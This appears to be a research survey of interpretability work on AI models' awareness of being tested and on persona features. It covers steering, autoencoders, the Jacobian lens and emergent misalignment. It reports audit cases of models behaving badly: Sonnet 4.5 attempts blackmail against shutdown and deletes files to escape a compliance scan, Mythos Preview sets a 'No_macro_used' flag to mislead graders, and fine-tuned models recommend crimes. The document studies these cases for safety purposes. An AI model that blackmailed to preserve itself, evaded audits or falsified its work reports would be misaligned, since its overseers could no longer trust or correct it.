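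These rates come from small counts, since 9 per cent means nine prompts and the few per cent in the sabotage test means one or a few replies out of 50. They also stayed below the rates for the older Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions on about 11 per cent of the honeypots and more than 40 per cent of the sabotage prompts. So suspicion of being tested can't account for all of the improvement between the two models. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the vectors. Almost all of them stopped it from mentioning tests, and some raised its rate of misconduct on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's.

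In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an AI assistant that has been sharing its company's techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the files without leaving a log entry. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete anything and promised to be open about the situation. When the auditors used a single vector to steer it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

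The unsteered reply didn't mention a test, so the steering may have removed an unstated suspicion. But the steered model also wrote no reasoning about the deletion, though it usually does when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take every action the scenario offered without considering the ethics, or may have somewhat impaired its reasoning.

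The auditors repeated the experiment in longer conversations, in which another model played out 50 scenarios and scored the results. They had to use weaker steering to keep the model coherent. Two vectors, the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or with where the scenario was leading, and didn't pursue harmful aims of its own.

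In these conversations, settings with fewer mentions of testing tended to have more concerning behaviour. Anthropic points out that an internal recognition of the test might cause both the mentions and the restraint, or that writing the suspicion down might cause the restraint.

Steering doesn't show how much a pattern affects behaviour when nobody intervenes. To estimate this, the auditors sampled ten replies to each honeypot prompt from the earlier snapshot and measured the four features that had grown during training. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which ones would be misaligned slightly better than chance. The predictions were weaker, but still better than chance, when the auditors measured the features on the prompt alone. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the natural variation in behaviour. As with the open-model probes,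 steering changed behaviour much more clearly than the features predicted it.

### Natural language autoencoders

With steering vectors, auditors can only test for things they have thought of in advance. For its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and later for that of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a method that puts activations into words without asking about any particular property. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

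1. They take an activation from one layer of the model under study, about two-thirds of the way through. This model stays unchanged throughout.
2. A second copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes an explanation consisting of a few short passages.
3. A third copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the explanation and produces a list of numbers. This copy has just the layers up to the one that supplied the activation.
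4. The squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations is the error. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

The idea is that an explanation must contain a good deal of what is in the activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

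1 − (error of the reconstruction) ÷ (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the explanations to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some of the text became nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

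They also checked whether the explanations describe something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, also changed related words such as "carrots", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They steered the model with the difference between the two results. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line and "mouse" or "house" usually took its place, although some lines were garbled.

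In another test, they told the model to give an odd number but promised a reward for even ones in the system prompt. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit doesn't mention the answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

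### Errors in the explanations

The explanations contain many false statements. Some quote sentences that aren't in the text, and one named a Korean chronicle that was never cited in the text, which was about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the original text. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

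These checks only work for claims about the text. A claim that the model suspects a trap has no original to be compared with. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation about company emails and blackmail that the scene is a test, even if the model under study had not.

The early training may make this worse. The prompt for the first summaries asked Claude to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage, and the researchers say this wording is deliberately leading. Explanations that read like reports of someone's thoughts do so partly because of this instruction. The researchers recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming any finding with another method.

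### How often the method finds unstated awareness

To measure unstated awareness of being tested, the researchers generated an explanation for each of 50 random tokens from every Opus 4.6 transcript. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations. They applied this method to 16 evaluations and to samples of real use.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the method found awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned a test in any of them. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai. It was above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model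 never mentioned a test.

The method flags a transcript if any one of 50 explanations mentions a test, so the result is sensitive to rare errors. If it wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5 per cent of all transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Two people agreed with the grading model on 97 per cent of 186 explanations, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of this size. The low rate in real conversations is better evidence that false flags are rare, because it comes from the same procedure. In a sample of 50 coding sessions from inside the company, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

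The method also made the opposite error in the blackmail test, where it found awareness less often than the model stated it. The method covered only fifty tokens of a reply that runs to thousands, and even explanations for tokens right next to a stated suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

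A model can recognise where a question comes from without treating the present conversation as a test. The grader accepted as awareness an explanation that described thinking through a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of hard science questions), and some explanations for programming problems named the benchmark. Devbunova raised a similar objection about format in open models. The objection applies more to the 26 per cent on SWE-bench than to the 16 per cent on the coding test.

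Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to validate the measure by having Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. For example, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. The rewriting changes the style of the prompts as well as their realism, so it doesn't answer the objection about format.

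They also used the steering vectors from the Opus 4.6 audit. The auditors had computed these at every layer by subtracting the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The steering strength was at most a tenth of the length of an average activation in the middle of the model. In six evaluations, steering towards testing raised measured awareness and steering away lowered it. This would be expected if the method works, but it is a weak check, because a verbaliser reading an activation with a "testing" vector added might mention testing even if the model had not identified the situation as a test.

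The audit had steered the model only away from the idea that it was being tested, on nine alignment evaluations. In six of them, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested, stated or unstated, even without steering, so there was little to suppress. In the other three, stated and unstated awareness both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. These measurements of awareness don't show whether the model's behavior changed too.

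The most striking finding in Mythos Preview came from a training task whose instructions told the model not to use macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the explanations, the model was reasoning about whoever would grade the task and treated the variable as a way to mislead them. None of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote. The output shows the mismatch between the code and the variable, but the intention to mislead is inferred from the explanations, and claims of that kind are the hardest to verify.

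### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a second way of reading activations, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens identifies patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later, so it can detect things the model could mention but hasn't.

To build the lens, the researchers ask how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would alter the final-layer activations at the same position and at later ones. The table of all these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

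J = average of (change in a final activation ÷ change in the activation at this layer)

In any single text, a change might make "fake" more likely only because the next sentence is about forged paintings. Averaging across texts leaves the general tendency to bring up the word. The researchers then multiply J by the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into token scores. This gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for a word is the projection of the activation onto that word's direction. Sorting the scores produces a readable list of words.

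An experiment suggests that these directions influence the output as well as reflect it. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced that component with an equally strong one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They also split the activation pattern for a concept into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent.

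The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and it doesn't show how the words on a list relate to one another. The lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and sometimes in later layers too. The researchers also found that well-practised processing, such as continuing a passage in Spanish, can go on without involving the lens's directions, so the lens could also miss a habit of misbehaving.

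The lens agrees fairly well with natural language autoencoders. The researchers scored activations from audits of Opus 4.6 by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" stood out against 100 unrelated words. This score separated positions where the autoencoder had detected awareness of a test from a sample of other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. The two methods work quite differently, so they are less likely to share an error, though both could still misclassify a fictional subject as suspicion of being tested.

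### Blackmail with "fake" and "fictional" removed

The researchers then used the lens on a version of the scenario in which Claude reads about an executive's affair and its own coming shutdown. The lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal" as Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read the shutdown notice. But the lens had already shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

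To see whether this recognition affected the outcome, the researchers chose 28 tokens indicating that the scene was artificial, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation", "mock", "testing" and fragments such as "hypoth". All had ranked among the top 20 somewhere in the six versions of the prompt. The researchers removed these tokens' directions from the model's activations at every token position, in the middle and later layers where the lens is most informative. They ran each version 30 times with the directions intact and 30 times without them.

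| | Intact model | 28 directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

With so few cases, the true rate after removal could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 12 per cent, even if all the runs were independent. The uncertainty is larger because runs on the same six prompts are not fully independent. The true rate in the intact model could also be around 1 per cent, even though there were no cases in 180 runs.

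This experiment compares the ablated model only with the intact one, so it shows that removing these 28 directions changed the behaviour, but not that removing 28 others would have left it unchanged. The Sonnet 4.5 system card provides weak evidence that it would have, since random features caused no misconduct in similar scenarios. But the auditors steered with those features instead of ablating them, and steering can push the projection past zero. The closest control would remove the directions for 28 words that are just as active in these prompts but unrelated to tests, such as words about email or office life.

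### Did the model behave well because it suspected a test?

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary written for a wider audience, calls the result concerning and suggests that the model may originally have behaved well partly because it knew it was being evaluated. Several findings support this interpretation. The intact model often opened its reasoning by calling the scenario a test of its ethics. With the directions removed, it treated the shutdown as real, and in some runs it argued that blackmail was its only option. The system card reports similar effects from quite different vectors, and random features didn't reproduce them.

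Still, suspicion accounts for only part of the good behaviour. In 167 of the 180 runs, the model did not attempt blackmail after the suspicion was removed, and in most of these it reasoned that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. In the financial crimes test, no vector produced any misconduct. Anthropic also notes that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, so the result does not imply that it behaves well in order to deceive its testers.

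Alternatively, suspicion of contrived situations may help the model recognise misuse, much as suspicion of fake-looking emails protects people from fraud. If so, removing the suspicion makes the model easier to manipulate, and its behaviour afterwards is a poor guide to how the intact model would respond to real manipulation.

Other readings from the lens fit this idea. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, the lens showed "fake" together with "injection" and "fraud", and the model ignored the results. "Fake" also appeared when Opus 4.6 invented a software bug and presented it as real. The list of 28 tokens also includes "sham" and "fals". The direction therefore seems to respond to falsehood in general, including the model's own, and not only to tests. Removing it could weaken the model's sense of dishonesty along with its suspicion of being tested. The same doubt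 applies to the system card's feature for "fake or suspicious content". The steered model tended to go along with harmful instructions, as one would expect of a more gullible model.

Two transcripts from the audits count against the simplest version of this explanation. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on private user data while writing that this violated the stated policy. In another scenario, it described villagers poisoned by a mine and still prioritized production. In both cases it could still identify what was wrong. The contrast between fictional and real scenarios also had strong effects, although neither of its prompts mentions deceit or harm. Blackmail also differs from misuse because nobody in that scenario asks the model to do it.

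The intervention may also have damaged the model's reasoning. When Anthropic researchers removed all the most active lens directions, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its multi-step reasoning ability, so fluent text doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is intact. Removing 28 directions is a much smaller intervention, but a model might also need the words "scenario", "hypoth" and "experiment" to work out what would happen if it did something.

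General damage to the model doesn't explain the blackmail runs very well, though. In the published excerpts, the model follows the situation, assesses the threat and chooses a way to stop it, which takes several steps. The file deletion in the system card could more easily be explained by general damage, since the steered model gave no reasoning at all. Testing the altered models on ordinary planning tasks, and on ethical decisions outside staged scenarios, would show how much else the interventions had changed.

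The best explanation of the blackmail result is that the model's good behavior depends somewhat on suspicion, and that an unknown share of the effect comes from a weaker sense of what is false or dishonest. Auditors could also separate these two causes by making the scenario more convincing instead of changing the activations. A model that behaves well only when suspicious should then behave worse, while one that uses suspicion to detect manipulation would still be able to do so. The rewritten prompts for Opus 4.6 show that small changes in wording can lower measured awareness, so auditors could compare the model's behavior on the original and rewritten versions.

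## Trait vectors and the "toxic persona" feature

A model represents the character it is writing as, and developers can change that character by accident. For example, a company that fine-tunes a chat model on the company's data may find that the model flatters users more or makes up more facts. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed *persona vectors* as a way to detect and prevent such changes.

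### How to build a persona vector

A persona vector is a contrast vector for a character trait. Language models generate the data for it from a short description, so researchers can try the method on almost any trait they can put into words. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed it closely to build a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B:

1. They described altruistic answers in one sentence and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas.
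2. They gave the model each dilemma ten times, five times with an instruction to answer altruistically and five times with an instruction to do the opposite. Chen and colleagues put these opposed instructions in the system prompt, which a model reads before the user's message.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scored the 500 answers from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored less. This removes cases in which the model ignored its instructions.
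4. They averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and, at each layer, subtracted the mean for the non-altruistic answers from the mean for the altruistic ones.

Adding the vector changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. In a game where it could give away any part of $100, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering.

In a game with a partner who had betrayed it before, a model steered with a forgiveness vector used more forgiving language but sent less money, explaining that it wanted to rebuild trust cautiously. The judge model rated these answers as highly forgiving. Because a judge of text also selects the examples used to build the vector, the method may capture how a trait sounds better than how someone with that trait would act.

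A vector's name can also be misleading. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested whether a sycophancy vector could distinguish advice that pushed back against the user from advice that didn't. The vector's AUROC was 0.57, barely better than guessing.

### Predicting and preventing the effects of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced, and offers a simple possible explanation. Fine-tuning can have much the same effect as adding a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b is a multiple of the persona vector v, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering with v, and the distance that activations have moved along v indicates how much the trait has grown.

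The same reasoning suggests a way to prevent the change, called *preventative steering*. Suppose a model's activations have a projection of 1 along the sycophancy vector v, and imitating some flattering training data requires a projection of 4. If the developer adds 3v during training, the activations already have the required projection, so training should do little to change the weights in that direction. When the developer stops adding 3v after training, the projection returns to 1.

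Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it on three open models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, building the vectors with Chen and colleagues' unmodified procedure. Fine-tuning on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination raised the models' rate of that trait from between 4 and 34 per cent to between 89 and 100 per cent. The table gives the results with the strongest steering during training and, for the models trained on hallucinated answers, the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench.

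| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | HarmBench success, no steering | HarmBench success, steered against hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Preventative steering therefore reduced the two traits, but most of the models still showed a good deal of both. The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Most of that effect appeared at moderate strengths, when the models still hallucinated in over 96 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had made the models less likely to refuse, so the steering may mainly have prevented this side effect. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also didn't test a random vector, so some of the benefit might come from adding any vector of that size during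 training.

The reverse experiment provides some evidence for the proposed mechanism. Drake and Eberstadt, cited in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), subtracted a persona direction during harmful fine-tuning. The rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions rose from 24 to 51 per cent, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. We would expect this if training compensates for whatever the experimenter adds or takes away, but Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once.

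### Behaviours that the standard method misses

The subtraction only works if the model will produce both kinds of answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When the system prompt told gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused to answer, so the method had no evil answers to average and couldn't produce a vector.

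They then built the vector from a version of the same model that someone else had fine-tuned to prioritize completing a task over honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average score for evil to 61.6 out of 100 at the best layer. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the failed extraction that the model couldn't behave this way.

The standard deviation of those scores was 44.4, close to the largest value possible with that average, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil at all. In some of the remaining refusals, the model's reasoning began to move towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length for comparison, and gpt-oss-20b scored its own answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

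The method also reveals little about traits that a model already expresses strongly. In both models, all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, scored at least 70 without steering, and steering raised them by 10 points or less. There may be a direction for such a trait, but its score has little room to rise.

### Emergent misalignment

Chen and colleagues' "evil" vector matters partly because of something Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. This is called *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies the term only if the harmful behaviour comes from the fine-tuning and appears outside the subject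 of the training data. This excludes a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it, and a model that has simply become less capable.

Nadaf reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. When the training requests said the insecure code was for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. The code was almost unchanged, so the writer's implied intentions seem to have mattered.

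In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on wrong answers from any one area, but not when trained on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

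The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The model learned from scores and had no bad answers to copy. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

### How OpenAI found feature 10

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared its SAE features before and after fine-tuning:

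1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
3. They numbered the features by the size of this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models. Feature 10 had the tenth-largest rise.
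4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
5. They steered the misaligned models away from these ten features to see whether their behaviour improved.
6. They read the texts on which each feature was most active.

The SAE's features came from pretraining text, so this procedure could find existing patterns that fine-tuning had strengthened but not entirely new ones.

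Feature 10 had the strongest effect of the ten. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The other nine candidates provide a rough control, because they also became more active during fine-tuning but most affected behaviour less.

The increase in feature 10's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. That result is partly circular, since the researchers had looked for features that became more active in misaligned models. Models trained on mixtures of good and bad answers provide better evidence. Feature 10 became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers didn't appear until the share of bad answers reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The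 feature was also more active in a GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main test of misalignment but was more deceptive in other tests.

Wang and colleagues call feature 10 the "toxic persona" feature and give several reasons to think it represents a kind of character. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it was strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a role. When they steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered like a comically evil character.

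The proposed explanation is that models learn many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. Those characters have other bad habits, which then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

### How little training restored good behaviour

Wang and colleagues then took the GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with health advice. That makes 140 examples, though the study gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. All three figures are far below the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment.

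After 180 steps of retraining, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level on a wider set of tests. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour without undoing what the model originally learned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a possible flaw in such results. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They also say in the abstract that rapid recovery largely disappeared, but one of their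 plots of the matched data still shows recovery soon after the switch to safe advice. They used a different model and different data from OpenAI's, so the result is mainly a reason to repeat OpenAI's experiment with answers of equal length.

### Four open models and a million web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search for features on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers to questions in the same area, so that changes due to the subject matter alone would cancel out. From the features that differed most, they selected 126 whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or something similar. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when used for steering.

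The table compares the strongest feature in each model with the highest rate from fine-tuning. Both columns include only cases with at most 10 per cent incoherent answers.

| Model | Label of the strongest feature | Misaligned answers, steering | Misaligned answers, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
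| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 21.3% |

As a control, they steered each model with 50 features chosen at random from those that had also risen during fine-tuning. The best coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.2 per cent or less for the random features and between 2.2 and 4.6 per cent for the selected ones. They report these averages for three models, but not for Gemma 3 27B, the source of the 62 per cent figure.

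Steering away from a feature that causes misalignment doesn't always remove the misalignment. Steering away from a Gemma 2 feature labelled "megalomaniacal declarations" brought the fine-tuned models' misalignment close to 1 per cent, but steering away from the strongest features in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't work across all three subjects. In Llama, steering towards a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent after training on bad medical advice.

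Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kind of text that might have produced these features by measuring how active 23 of them were on a million web pages from an open pretraining dataset. The pages that activated them most included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and control, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Because the models' training data is secret, this shows what activates the features but only suggests where they came from.

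The team then trained models on the pages they had found. This usually made the intended feature more active but didn't reliably cause misalignment. Even after the team cleaned up the text and added a suitable question to each page, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. When models were trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on each page, the rate reached 10.4 per cent and answers stayed mostly coherent. Questions and answers based on random pages produced a rate of 4.0 per cent under the same conditions.

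So the subject matter has some effect, but training on text about villains isn't enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that question-and-answer data does this efficiently. They can't yet tell whether this is because of the question-and-answer format or some other property of model-written text.

### A character or a harmful style?

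Feature 10 clearly affects misbehaviour, but this doesn't establish that GPT-4o has adopted a character. The feature could instead encode a sneering tone or violent subject matter. Texts about villains usually contain both, so reading the feature's top examples can't show which of the three it encodes. The words most closely aligned with its direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", which suggest a topic as much as a character. The labels of the other nine features mostly describe a tone or genre, such as sarcasm, understatement, scathing reviews and fan fiction.

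The best argument against this alternative comes from the training data. Training on subtly wrong advice about cars caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, even though the subtly wrong advice is neither violent nor sneering. Feature 10 was active in all the misaligned models. Something must connect dull, wrong advice with toxic speech, and a plausible link is the kind of person who would produce both.

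The security-course experiment supports the same conclusion, but Nadaf didn't reproduce its behavioural result in Qwen2.5-14B. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the educational version.

Nadaf also tried to separate character from style directly. He ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the prompt. Repeating this in four subject areas produced a small set of directions that the areas largely shared. Similar comparisons for style and topic gave two more sets. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the character directions overlapped with the style directions by 0.18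 and with the topic directions by 0.10.

This is good evidence that the character directions aren't just a general direction for style. However, Nadaf's example of style is formal versus casual language, while the rival explanation for feature 10 is that it represents a harmful or mocking tone. The activations might also retain the idea of danger from the system prompt without representing a speaker. A stricter test would compare a courteous fraudster, who should activate a feature for bad characters, with a rude but honest adviser, who should activate a feature for a nasty tone.

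Nadaf then removed the character directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. The result was the same when Nadaf excluded the part of the character directions that overlapped with a direction for the default Assistant. Adding the character directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers, while adding a random vector of the same length produced none.

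These interventions show that the directions affect the model's behaviour, but not what they represent. Removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it had no narrow behaviour to generalise. When Nadaf removed them only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36 per cent, which suggests that the fine-tuned model may also produce it in other ways.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a general evil persona. If it did, they reason, the model should misbehave about equally on all sorts of prompts. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt was from the training data, then scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. The scores fell as distance increased, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations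 of model and dataset. They then compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models instructed to be evil.

| Model | Correlation after fine-tuning | Correlation when instructed to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the average correlations, which were −0.745 after fine-tuning and −0.082 with the instruction. But the second average combines a strong positive correlation in Gemma with a strong negative one in Olmo, where the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a persona. A model might also take on a bad character only when a prompt resembles its training data, which would produce the same decline with distance.

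Their other results are harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, halved its effect on average, although the content stayed the same. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from training on medical advice and on insecure code were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but ablating the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3 per cent.

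Fine-tuning might also weaken the model's ability to keep characters apart, without moving it towards any particular one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while keeping its answers to personality questionnaires the same for each character it plays. If the Assistant still moved towards harmful characters while the others stayed distinct, a weaker ability to keep characters apart couldn't be the whole explanation.

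Steered models don't behave much like one consistent person. In GPT-4o, steering with feature 10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Other features, such as one for sarcasm, produced those errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. In Gemma 2, three features each produced a different kind of extremist answer to the same prompt, and Gemma 3 sometimes described its cruel suggestions as hypothetical.

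Like the "desperate" vector in Claude, feature 10 responds to characters that the model only reads about. It most likely represents how a certain kind of bad character talks, and fine-tuning probably makes the model draw on this pattern, among others, when it answers as the Assistant. "Persona" is a reasonable label for this pattern, but a high reading doesn't mean a new character has replaced the Assistant.

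## The Assistant Axis and drift away from the default persona

A chatbot can leave its default character without any further training. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes two cases. In 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a newspaper columnist that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife. A year later, users found that if they addressed Microsoft's Copilot as "SupremacyAGI", it sometimes demanded their submission and threatened them.

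Persona vectors and feature 10 each track one kind of change in character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general measure that tracks how far a model has moved from the Assistant, whatever character it has moved towards. They studied three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### From 275 roles to one axis

They began by building a vector for each of a large number of characters:

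1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including consultants, gamers, oracles and hives, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. They generated 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role.
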